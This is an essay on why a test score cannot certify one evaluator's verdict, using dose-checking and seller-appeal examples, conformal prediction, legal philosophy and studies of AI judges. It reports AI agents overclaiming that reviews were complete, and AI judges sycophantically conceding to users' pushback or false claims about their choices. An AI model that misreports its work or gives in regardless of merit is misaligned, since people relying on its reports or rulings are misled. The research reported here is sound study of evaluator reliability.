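The split is invented, but real evaluators' accuracy can vary a great deal with the material, as it did for the crowd workers who labelled bird photographs. It varies for AI judges too. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that lets an AI judge decline items so that its error rate on the rest stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 25%, even the smallest judge could decide nearly all the items in two easy question sets. With a limit of 20%, one small judge could decide fewer than 15% of the items in two harder sets. When a stronger model had written the answers, the best judge could decide only 53% of the items in one of the harder sets.

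### What an average error rate permits

A short proof shows how many unreliable judgements an average can conceal. Let ε be the average probability of error over the batch, and let *s* be the share of items whose own probability of error is *t* or more. Those items alone add at least *s* × *t* to the average, and the other items cannot add less than zero. So *s* × *t* is at most ε, and

*s* ≤ ε ÷ *t*.

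If an evaluator's average error rate over 1,000 items is 4%, as many as 80 of its judgements could each have at least a 50% chance of being wrong. For example, an evaluator who tossed a coin for 80 items and judged the other 920 perfectly would make 40 mistakes on average. The limit of 80 comes from Markov's inequality. It is the average error rate divided by the chosen chance of error (4% / 50% = 8% of the items), and the same calculation gives the limits for other averages.

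| Probability of error on the item | Average 12.1% | Average 4% | Average 1% | Average 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | all 1,000 | up to 400 | up to 100 | up to 10 |
| 25% or more | up to 484 | up to 160 | up to 40 | up to 4 |
| 50% or more | up to 242 | up to 80 | up to 20 | up to 2 |
| 100% | up to 121 | up to 40 | up to 10 | 1 |

The first column uses the 95% upper bound for 2 misses in 50, which is the figure a cautious buyer should start from. These numbers are limits, and most batches will contain fewer unreliable judgements than the limit allows. But the average doesn't show how many there are or which ones they are.

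An average error rate of 0.05% or less would allow at most one coin-flip among the 1,000 verdicts. Showing that the rate is that low takes 5,990 test items without a miss, and even then one of the verdicts could be a coin-flip.

An AI judge may be closer to the bottom row of the table than a person is. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a judge that decided whether AI agents had admitted to leaving a review incomplete. It judged each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 705 of them. A judge this consistent has a probability of error close to either 0 or 1 on most items. If its error rate were 4%, it would get about 40 items in 1,000 wrong almost every time, so asking it again would seldom expose the mistake.

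### Choosing a reference class

To put a figure on one judgement, the buyer has to treat it as a member of some class and use the error rate of that class. Suppose the buyer keeps test records for the whole workforce. One of the 1,000 AI answers gives the dose of a medicine, and the evaluator accepted it in the sixth hour of her shift. The records might look like this:

| Class | Test items | Misses | Error rate |
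|---|---|---|---|
| All evaluators, all subjects | 2,000 | 160 | 8% |
| This evaluator, all subjects | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| All evaluators, medicine doses | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| This evaluator, medicine doses | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| This evaluator, medicine doses, sixth hour | 0 | 0 | unknown |

Every row describes a class that includes the dose verdict, and the arithmetic in each is correct. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the reference-class problem. A narrower class resembles the verdict more closely but contains fewer tests, and one miss in 3 tests is consistent with an error rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The narrowest class contains only the dose verdict itself, which the buyer cannot test because a live item has no known answer.

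A common rule, to use the narrowest class that has enough data, does not settle this case because "this evaluator" and "medicine doses" overlap and neither contains the other. The buyer can use a model to combine them. Evaluators in general err about three times as often on doses as on all items together, so if the same ratio holds for this evaluator, her error rate on doses is about 12.5%. But her ratio could differ if she is a former pharmacist or has misread the one rule in the scoring guide that covers doses, and 3 dose items are too few to test whether it does.

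The error rate for a broad class can also be wrong for every member of it. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a method that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. Its overall error rate might be 5%, which is not the probability of error for either group. In the same way, the evaluator's 4% error rate across the batch combines a 1% rate on routine items with a 60% rate on hard ones, so it does not apply to any single item.

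### The limit on case-by-case guarantees

A statistical method that gave each item its own guarantee might avoid this choice. Statisticians have studied whether such a method is possible in their work on conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of possible answers for each item instead of a single one. The set is built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

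For example, suppose a buyer runs an AI judge on 99 test items and records how much confidence it gave to the correct verdict on each. The judge then reads a new answer and gives 97% confidence to "acceptable" and 3% to "unacceptable". The buyer checks how often the correct verdict got 3% or less on the test items. Suppose that happened on only 2 of the 99. If "unacceptable" were correct, the new item would then be among the lowest 3 of 100. This is below the 5% cut-off, so the buyer drops "unacceptable" and the set contains only "acceptable". If it had happened on 8 of the 99, both verdicts would stay in the set, and the buyer would have learned only that the judge was unsure.

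This requires no assumption about how the judge makes mistakes. If the new item is exchangeable with the test items, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 100, so the right answer falls among the lowest five at most 5% of the time. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested such guarantees on AI judges, using 16 combinations of judge and scoring criterion at four confidence levels. In every case, the sets contained the right score at least as often as promised.

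However, the 95% is an average over items. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells each patient how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's statements could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right more often for everyone else. A 24-year-old patient would want a guarantee that holds for people of that age.

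Vovk proved that such a guarantee is useless if it must hold for every individual case with no assumptions about the data. The proof builds on a result in Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). For a two-choice judgement, a method with a 95% guarantee for every item must include "acceptable" in its set of possible answers at least 95% of the time, and likewise "unacceptable". It therefore includes both at least 90% of the time, whatever the item.

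Two worlds could be identical except that the answer about the dose is acceptable in one and unacceptable in the other. The dose answer is not among the test items, so any given test results are equally likely in both worlds. For the guarantee to hold in both, the set must contain "acceptable" 95% of the time in the first world and "unacceptable" 95% of the time in the second. Because the method has the same information in both worlds, its set must contain each label that often in each world. More test items do not help unless one of them is the dose answer itself.

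The buyer can learn more about individual judgements in two ways. If the same item comes up many times, the buyer can use the results for that item alone, as Vovk points out. The buyer can also assume that similar items behave similarly and, with enough data, say something useful about individual cases. This assumption is often reasonable, but it is risky where a small change, such as an extra zero in a dose, reverses the right verdict.

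Asking for a probability of error on each item, instead of a verdict, does not solve the problem. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies intervals for each item's own probability of a "yes", where a "yes" could mean that the evaluator is wrong. Suppose her true chance of error is 4% on every item. With 5,000 test items, the buyer could measure her average error rate to within about half a percentage point. But by Barber's formula, if items do not repeat, a 95% interval for the probability of error on one item must be at least 40 percentage points wide on average to be valid without assumptions. At 99% confidence, it must be at least 87.5 points wide. Adding test items would not lower these minimums, because the formula does not depend on the number of test items.

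These results rule out guarantees, but useful warnings are still possible. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* reports that the judges' errors tended to be larger on documents for which the method returned wide sets of possible scores, and attributes this to the documents being hard to judge. A wide set is therefore a good reason to look at an item again, while a narrow set is encouraging but may still be wrong.

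*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) presents an AI judge that translates mathematical answers into Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. The method gives a formal bound on the judge's error rate over the answers it accepts, but the paper states that this "does not certify individual mathematical truth".

### Guarantees for groups named in advance

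Groups lie between the whole batch and the single item. Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could guarantee 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude way is to ensure that the method is wrong for at most 0.5% of the whole population, because it then cannot be wrong for more than 5% of any tenth of it. The ε ÷ *t* bound follows from the same reasoning. Barber and colleagues proved that, for numerical predictions, no method can do essentially better if the guarantee has to cover every possible group.

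An evaluator with an average error rate of 4% could still be wrong on up to 80% of the items in a group of 50. To be sure that her error rate is at most 4% in every possible group of 50, the buyer would need her overall rate to be 0.2% or less, and showing that takes 1,497 test items without a miss. The requirement is so strict because "every possible group" includes groups nobody would think to name, such as the 50 items on which she is most likely to be wrong.

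A buyer who names the groups in advance can learn much more by testing each one separately. In the batch of routine and hard items, 50 tests on hard items alone would produce about 30 misses, which would put the evaluator's error rate on hard items between 45% and 74%. The buyer would then know not to rely on those verdicts. Vovk's version of conformal prediction also treats groups separately, comparing each new item only with test items in the same category. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) describes the search for weaker guarantees of this kind as an active area of research.

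Someone must be able to sort the items before knowing which verdicts are wrong. Subject and length are easy to record, but difficulty often isn't, because an answer with a subtle error can look routine.

The number of tests needed also grows quickly. Suppose the buyer divides the work into five subjects, two levels of difficulty and two halves of the shift, which makes 20 groups. Showing that the evaluator errs on less than 1% of items takes 299 clean tests in each group, or 5,980 in all, to support claims about 1,000 live judgements. This gives the buyer 95% confidence in each of the 20 claims separately. For 95% confidence that all 20 are true together, each group needs 597 clean tests, or 11,940 in all. With 20 evaluators instead of one, there are 400 groups, and even 95% confidence in each claim separately takes 119,600 tests.

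Even after testing each group separately, the buyer has only averages. If the error rate in a group is 1%, the evaluator could still be right only half the time on 2% of the items. Testing by group is most useful when a few groups, such as medicine doses, matter a great deal and the buyer can afford to test them thoroughly.

### Evidence that would have been the same either way

Another argument against certifying a single judgement from a test score applies however high the score is. It comes from a long debate in philosophy and law about whether courts should decide cases on statistics alone.

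In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines that Mrs. Smith breaks both legs when a weaving taxi forces her off the road at night. She cannot see its colour. Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis in town that night, and Green Cab runs the others. The probability that a red cab caused the accident is therefore 0.6, and a civil court usually requires only that a claim be more probable than not. Yet most people are uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay.

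A higher probability does not remove the discomfort. In Thomson's second case, Tice and Simonson independently shoot at a man. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires 5, and a single pellet kills the man, so there is a 95% probability that Tice fired it. In a survey Thomson cites, more than two-thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95% or lower, but she still expects her readers to hesitate before convicting Tice of murder.

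Thomson thinks people want evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi being red would explain why it looked that way. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection with the accident, so if a jury relies on that share alone and gets the right answer, it is "just luck".

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two cases with equal probabilities. In one, a witness who is right 70% of the time identifies a bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily accept the witness's testimony but usually will not rule against the company on its market share alone.

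They explain that a belief should be sensitive to the truth, meaning that the person would probably not have held it if it had been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses. The same contrast applies to a lottery. Someone who holds one ticket in a million does not know that it has lost, but someone who reads the winning numbers in a newspaper does, even though newspapers sometimes print the wrong numbers.

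This kind of sensitivity differs from the one medical statisticians measure, but both matter for the verdict on the medicine dose. Suppose the buyer believes this verdict is right because the evaluator scored 48 out of 50. If the verdict had been wrong, the evaluator would still have scored 48 out of 50, because the test used other answers. The buyer's belief is therefore not sensitive, and a score of 4,800 out of 5,000 would not make it sensitive.

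The evaluator's own reading of the dose answer is evidence about that particular answer, just as the witness's sighting is evidence about that particular bus. If she catches 80% of bad answers, she would probably have rejected a dangerous dose. If she accepts everything without reading, she would have accepted a dangerous dose too, however well she scores on a test set made up mostly of good answers. On hard items, where she errs 60% of the time, her reading may be no better at detecting a dangerous dose than accepting everything. Her score therefore supports the verdict only indirectly, by helping to show how reliable her reading is, and doesn't count as separate evidence about the dose.

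Philosophers disagree about whether sensitivity is the right test. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge counterexamples to it, and claim only that a sensitive belief is better, other things being equal. Michael Pardo argues that "safety" should matter in law instead, which roughly means that the belief could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against his argument in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. The choice makes little difference to the dose verdict, because if the buyer cannot tell whether the item is routine or hard, the test score does not establish that the verdict could not easily have been wrong.

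### When 96% is good enough

The opposing view is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. The witness to the blue bus would be wrong about 30 of every 100 buses she identified, so relying on her also means relying on a frequency. The reference-class problem applies to her too, since she may be more reliable in daylight than at night. An expert who checks the medicine dose also has an error rate. If the buyer knows only that the evaluator is right on 96% of items like these, then the buyer should be 96% confident in any one of her verdicts.

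Thomson accepts much of this. She agrees that 0.6 is the degree of belief that a rational person ought to have about Red Cab, and that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics. Our confidence in a causal connection may itself rest on statistics. She replies that people who ask for individual evidence want some assurance that the evidence is connected to this particular case, rather than a higher probability. They can want that while admitting that the assurance is only probable.

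Enoch and colleagues go further towards the opposing view. They ask whether parents should want their children to live under a criminal court that convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. A buyer faces a similar choice if 990 of the 1,000 AI answers are acceptable. Accepting all of them unread produces 10 mistakes, while following an evaluator who errs on 4% produces about 40. If every mistake does the same harm, the buyer should accept them all, even though this means treating a dangerous answer the same as a good one.

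So it is often reasonable to act on the 96%. Suppose a wrong verdict would cost the buyer $20 and an expert check costs $5. At a 4% error rate, the expected loss on one verdict is 80 cents, so a check is not worth buying. Over the whole batch, the expected loss is about $790, while checking every verdict would cost $5,000. These totals are the same whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in the hard items, so an average is enough for a decision that treats all items alike.

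A batch's average error rate is not enough when the buyer can treat items differently. If somebody can pick out the 50 hard ones, checking them costs $250 and prevents about $600 of losses. The average is also a poor guide when the stakes vary. If a wrong dose could do $10,000 worth of harm, the expected loss is $400 even at a 4% error rate, and the check is clearly worth its price. The judgement somebody asks about is also not usually a random one. People tend to ask because an answer looks odd, the subject is difficult, or much depends on it, and all of these may make an error more likely than the average suggests.

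Acting on a probability is also different from vouching for the result. In Thomson's example, Bert has bought 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery, and his friend Alfred tells him to throw them away because "I know you are going to lose". If Bert won without a ticket, he would have to wait six months for his prize. When he learns that Alfred was relying only on the odds, he has a right to complain, whether he wins or loses. Alfred could honestly have said that Bert would probably lose, but by claiming to know, he invited Bert to rely on knowledge that Alfred did not have.

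The buyer can truthfully tell a patient that an evaluator accepted the dose and that the evaluator is right about 96% of the time on a mixed set of answers. But a "verified" label implies that someone has established that this particular dose is right, and the patient may rely on it. The more the patient could lose by doing so, the stronger the buyer's grounds for the label need to be. Testing the evaluator on another 50 items about other subjects would not strengthen those grounds much.

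### An automatic rejection on appeal

A harder test of both views is a judgement against a person who disputes it. Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI judge to screen would-be sellers, and software rejects every application the judge marks "unacceptable". An applicant appeals, and the company replies that the rejection stands because the judge got 96% of its test items right.

This reply is weak even on a purely statistical view. The 96% covers acceptances as well as rejections, and rejections can be much less reliable than verdicts overall, as they were for the evaluator who was right about only 40 of her 59 flags. The company needs the error rate among rejections. Suppose it has measured that rate properly, and 4% of rejections are wrong.

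An appeal changes the probability that the rejection was wrong. Of 1,000 rejected applicants, 40 should have been accepted. People who know they meet the rules have more reason to appeal, so suppose that 80% of those 40 do, compared with 10% of the 960 whom the judge rejected correctly.

| Rejected applicants | Number | Appeal | Do not appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected | 40 | 32 | 8 |
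| Rightly rejected | 960 | 96 | 864 |
| Share wrongly rejected | 4% | 25% | 0.9% |

A quarter of the people who appeal are right. That figure depends on the invented appeal rates, and it would still be 4% if people appealed regardless of merit. But the company cannot assume that merit makes no difference to who appeals, and someone who reasons only from probabilities has as much reason to reopen the case as someone who wants individual evidence.

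Under the argument from sensitivity, the company's reply also fails to address the appeal, because the company would send the same reply to all 128 people, including the 32 it had wronged. A better test score would only make the reply sound more convincing. To answer this applicant, somebody has to look at her application and say which rule it breaks.

Enoch and colleagues give a further reason, about incentives, which they adapt from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. They imagine a stadium where nearly everyone got in without paying. If a court will convict John, one of the spectators, because of what the rest of the crowd did, he gains nothing by buying a ticket. In the same way, if the marketplace rejects applicants because most people selling the same kind of goods break the rules, an honest seller gains little by following them. This objection is weaker if the AI judge responds to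 what is in each application, because a seller can then improve her chances by complying. The company would need to check this, for example by changing only the relevant facts in some applications and seeing whether the verdicts change.

The first, automatic rejection may still have been reasonable, since the company may have too many applications for people to read and 96% of its rejections are right. But reading the 128 appeals is a much smaller job. At $5 each, it costs $640, or $20 per wrongly rejected applicant if the reviewers find all 32.

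Whether the company should let a rejected seller trade in the meantime depends on two kinds of loss that Thomson distinguishes, the loss from acting on a false claim and the loss from failing to act on a true one. If a wrongly rejected seller loses her income and a wrongly admitted one does little damage, the company should let her trade until somebody has read her application. If it rejected her for suspected fraud, and a fraudulent seller could rob hundreds of customers in a week, the company can reasonably keep her out until then, provided the review is quick.

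## How to check a judgement that has to be right

The evaluator accepted an AI answer that gives the dose of a medicine, and someone is about to act on it. Her score of 48 out of 50 on other items cannot show whether this verdict is right, so the buyer needs new evidence about that answer. The buyer can get it in several ways, which differ a good deal in what they add.

### A second judgement by an expert

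Suppose an expert who errs on 3% of two-choice items judges the dose answer without seeing the evaluator's verdict, and also accepts it. If the evaluator errs on 4% of such items and the two make mistakes independently, the chance that both are wrong, given that they agree, is

(0.04 × 0.03) ÷ (0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97) = 0.13%.

This is a large improvement on 4%, but its size depends on how hard the item is. If the dose answer is a hard item, where the evaluator errs 60% of the time, the chance is 4.4%. If the expert also errs on 20% of the hard items, the chance rises to 27%.

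If the evaluator errs 4% of the time and the expert 3%, the expert is wrong in 43% of their disagreements, so a third opinion or a look at the underlying facts is worth paying for. On a hard item, where the evaluator errs much more often but the expert still errs only 3% of the time, the expert is right in 98% of the disagreements.

### A majority vote

The buyer can also ask three evaluators and follow the majority. If each errs independently at rate *e*, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

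3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³.

For an error rate of 4%, this gives 0.47%, or about 5 wrong verdicts in 1,000 instead of 40. But the formula assumes that every item is equally hard. The result is very different if the 4% comes from the mix of routine and hard items in the previous section.

| Items | One evaluator errs | Majority of three errs | Majority of nine errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 routine | 1% | 0.03% | practically never |
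| 50 hard | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| All 1,000 | 3.95% | 3.3% | 3.7% |

A majority vote removes nearly all the mistakes on routine items, where evaluators tend to be right, but adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely on hard items, where they tend to be wrong. With enough voters, the majority would get all 50 hard items wrong, and the overall error rate would be 5%, higher than for one evaluator alone.

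Split votes are more useful as a warning. In this example, the three evaluators would disagree on about 64 of the 1,000 items, 36 of them hard. If the buyer sent those 64 to an expert who was always right, about 11 wrong verdicts would remain, compared with about 33 under a plain majority vote. Those 11 are hard items on which all three evaluators made the same mistake. When the three agree on a hard item, they are wrong 77% of the time.

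The evaluators' mistakes coincide here only because they all find the same items hard. But a buyer who could not tell hard items from routine ones would measure a correlation of 0.44 between any two evaluators' errors.

### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough for a buyer to ask many of them about every item, so it matters how often they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

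Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract independent people too. The differences between pairs of models are more useful to the buyer. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. If an AI system recommends a dangerous dose because of a widespread error in its training data, a judge that learned the same error will accept the answer.

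Newer models still tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where one response was known to be better. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but they were wrong on the same pairs 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs, whereas three independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 98%. By the formula Kohli used, their three votes amounted to 1.4 effective votes.

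A panel can do worse than its best member. Kohli's panel of nine judges did so on three of four tasks, and on the fourth it beat its best judge by only 0.2 points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same result for 15 models answering legal questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Task | Majority of the panel | Best single model |
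|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, first set (9 judges) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences, second set (9) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible of two explanations (9) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two AI responses (9) | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law (15 models) | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison is a little unfair to the panels, since you can't tell which model is best without knowing the right answers. But a buyer with test items has some right answers, and using them to choose one good judge may be a better use of money than paying for nine.

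On at least 98.4% of the Colombian questions, one or more of the 15 models had the right answer, but it is hard to know which model to believe. Kohli found that asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the first task. A buyer therefore cannot find the items that AI judges get wrong just by looking for those that people find hard.

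Mixing different kinds of model helps somewhat, but adding models that are often wrong may not improve the verdict, even if their errors are independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, errors by leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by small, openly published ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, which was still less than the three leading models on their own. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed panel was right on 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models.

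### Escalating the uncertain cases

A buyer can let one AI judge decide the items it is confident about and pass the others on, instead of asking several judges about every item. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to do this with a guarantee. For each item, the judge gives a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The verdict stands if the confidence reaches a threshold λ. Otherwise, the item goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the method gives no verdict.

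The buyer chooses the highest tolerable rate of disagreement with people, say 10%, and the tolerable risk of exceeding that rate, also say 10%. The software then uses a calibration sample to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues usually used a sample of 500 items.

1. It starts with a very high threshold and counts how many calibration items pass it and on how many of those the judge disagrees with the human verdict.
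2. From these two numbers, it calculates an upper bound on the disagreement rate, using the exact binomial method.
3. If the bound is within the target, it lowers the threshold slightly, so that more items pass, and repeats the calculation.
4. It stops before the bound exceeds the target and keeps the last threshold that met it.

For example, if 100 items pass and the judge disagrees with people on 5, the 90% upper bound is about 9.1%, so the software tries a lower threshold. If 200 items pass at that threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 15, the observed disagreement rate is 7.5% but the upper bound is about 10.5%, so the software goes back to the higher threshold.

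The guarantee is that, with probability at least 90% over the choice of calibration sample,

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence of at least λ) ≥ 90%.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the confidence scores are, but poor scores leave few items above the threshold. Jung and colleagues found that when models were asked directly for their confidence, the scores they gave were much too high. The researchers got better scores by showing the model examples of several annotators' past choices, asking it to predict each annotator's verdict on the new item, and averaging the predictions.

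They tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena with three models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with the human vote on about 78% of them. With a target of 85% agreement, the method decided 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 repetitions, about as promised. A simpler rule, which accepted GPT-4's judgement whenever its stated confidence was at least 85%, met the target in 0.1% of repetitions. These models are old, but the guarantee does not depend on which model is the judge.

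The guarantee again covers a group, here the items on which the judge is confident. At a target of 85%, up to 15% of those verdicts may contradict the human verdict, and the dose answer may be among them. A judge that has learned a wrong dose will probably be confident about it, so the item will never reach a stronger judge. A stricter target reduces the risk but needs more labels. Guaranteeing 99% agreement requires at least 230 calibration items that pass the confidence threshold, with no disagreements among them. The target also measures agreement with people, who can be wrong, and on the Chatbot Arena data it meant agreement with one person's vote.

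The calibration sample must come from the same source as the new items. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of chatbots and tested on answers from others, the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging, although the topics and voters still came from a single website.

For an individual item, escalation is the useful part of the method. Human annotators agreed with each other less on the pairs it escalated (82%) than on those it decided (90%), so the escalated pairs were the more doubtful ones. Escalation doesn't catch confident mistakes, because only the escalated pairs are checked again.

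### Whether stated reasons certify a verdict

A buyer might ask the evaluator to explain why she accepted the dose, but people can give a specific, sensible explanation for a verdict they never gave. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, researchers secretly swapped the photograph a person had chosen for the one they had rejected, and most people then explained why they preferred the rejected one.

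Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with the kind of work used to train AI systems. Fifty people recruited on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. After some pairs, the next page showed the response they had picked and asked them to justify the choice. After four of the 20, it showed the other response instead, under a heading that labelled it as their choice.

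Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. Their justifications for swapped responses were about as long as those for responses they had actually chosen, and took about as much time. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

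The 91% probably overstates how easily an evaluator would defend a dangerous dose. The pairs were often close, and participants agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56% of them, so many may not have cared much which response they had picked. Some may also have noticed a swap without mentioning it. In all, 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation, and some justifications described the response the person had originally chosen. But a buyer who read only the written reasons would still have had little chance of finding the swapped verdicts.

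Wu also tested 15 AI judges by calmly telling each that it had preferred the response it had actually rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The low rates depended partly on the judge's earlier explanation still being in the conversation. When the first reply had contained only a label, four of the 15 judges accepted the false claim significantly more often. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

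Explanations still have uses. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 annotations of whether AI agents had disclosed private information, each with a written explanation. AI judges became more reliable when they could read people's labels and explanations for other responses to the same request, though some of that benefit may come from the labels. The researchers also used a language model to flag vague explanations, then reviewed the people who wrote many of them and removed those whose work was poor.

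Vague reasons can therefore help to expose careless evaluators, but specific reasons do not establish that a verdict is right. For a single item, specific reasons are useful mainly because they may name something the buyer can check. If the evaluator writes "The guideline allows 15 mg per kilogram, and the child weighs 20 kg", the buyer can check both facts and do the multiplication, whereas "The dose looks normal" gives the buyer nothing specific to check.

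### Evidence that somebody can check directly

With those facts, the largest permitted dose is 300 mg. If the AI answer recommends 3,000 mg, it is wrong under the guideline, even if the evaluator, the expert and a panel of nine models all approved it. The multiplication needs no medical knowledge, so a calculator can do it without the evaluator's misconceptions affecting the result. Unlike a test score, the comparison also depends on the dose in this particular answer.

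The buyer still has to confirm that the guideline is current and applies to this medicine, and that the child weighs 20 kg. Each is a smaller question than whether the answer is acceptable, and somebody can settle it by checking a document or weighing the child.

If an AI answer contains code to sort a list, the buyer can run it on a few lists and check the output. A wrong output proves that the code has a fault, provided the expected output is right, but a correct output proves only that the code works on that list. Code that passes ten tests could still fail on an empty list or one with repeated entries, so the buyer should choose tests that cover the cases that matter.

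A formal proof can cover every case at once. Once software has checked a proof in a language such as Lean, people no longer have to judge the argument, but they still have to confirm that the formal claim means the same as the original one. If the question was about all whole numbers and the formal version covers only positive ones, the software will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Reading one statement carefully is usually much easier than checking a long proof.

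Evaluators can collect such evidence as they work. The buyer can ask them to submit the guideline page and the calculation with each verdict on a dose, which makes the verdict quick to check later. Evaluators can't provide this kind of evidence for matters of taste.

### What an appeal adds

An appeal brings in someone who has a reason to look for mistakes and often knows the most about the case. A rejected seller on an online marketplace can point out that the AI judge misread her licence, or send a document it never had. The other checks mostly reuse the information available the first time.

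Appeals correct mistakes in only one direction. A seller whom the judge wrongly admitted will not complain, and a patient who receives a wrong dose may never find out. The buyer must look for those mistakes in other ways. People also cannot appeal effectively if the company doesn't tell them which rule it thinks they broke. Some who were wronged will not appeal at all, like the 8 out of 40 in the previous section's example.

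An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and has the power to reverse it. That person has to read the applicant's objection, but can judge the application before looking at the original decision. Running the same AI judge again adds little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

Letting an AI judge hear the objection may be worse. In another part of Wu's experiment, the researcher correctly recalled the judge's choice but added that the other response was much better and that the judge should reconsider. The 13 models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. If a marketplace's AI judge gave in that often regardless of the merits, it would reinstate about 29 of the 32 wronged sellers who appealed, but also about 88 of the 96 it had been right to reject. Wu's models were choosing between pairs of responses, often with no clear right answer, so they might give in less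 often on a plain question of fact. The company should test this by sending the judge some appeals that deserve to fail.

### When to check everything

All these checks cost money, and a buyer with 1,000 verdicts has to decide how many to check. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave manufacturers a simple rule for a similar problem, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out. Leaving an item unchecked costs, on average, the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. Checking it costs the price of a check. So it pays to check every item when

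error rate > cost of a check ÷ cost of an error,

and to check none when the error rate is lower. If a check costs $2 and an error costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.2%. The evaluator's estimated error rate of 4% is 20 times as high, so the buyer should check all 1,000 verdicts. This costs $2,000 and prevents losses of about $40,000. To justify checking none, the buyer would have to show that she errs on less than 0.2% of items, which takes 1,497 test items without a miss.

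In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit it bought at 30 cents each. A faulty circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing them all was worthwhile only if more than 1% were faulty. Only 0.015% were, and with 60 circuits in each set, the company was wasting almost $18 per set. In another example, checking a department store transaction cost 25 cents and a mistake cost $500, so the threshold was 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so checking everything was cheaper.

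The rule's assumptions suit circuits better than judgements. The rule covers one kind of part, and it assumes that a faulty part always makes the finished product fail, that the maker tests every finished product, and that good replacements are available. Errors in judgement may never be discovered, and a wrong dose can do irreversible harm, so the loss from an error is much harder to estimate. The rule also assumes that a check finds the error. If the expert catches only 80% of the evaluator's errors, each check prevents less loss on average, and the threshold rises to 0.25%.

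Verdicts also vary in kind more than circuits do, so the buyer should apply the rule to each group separately. In the previous section's example, a check costs $5 and an error costs $20, so checking saves money only when the error rate is above 25%. Only the hard items exceed that rate.

Most importantly, the error rate has to be stable. Papadakis points out that the rule assumes that control charts monitor the process continuously and that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. So even a buyer who should check "none" must keep sampling to find out whether the rate has changed. SPC for Excel gives the same warning.

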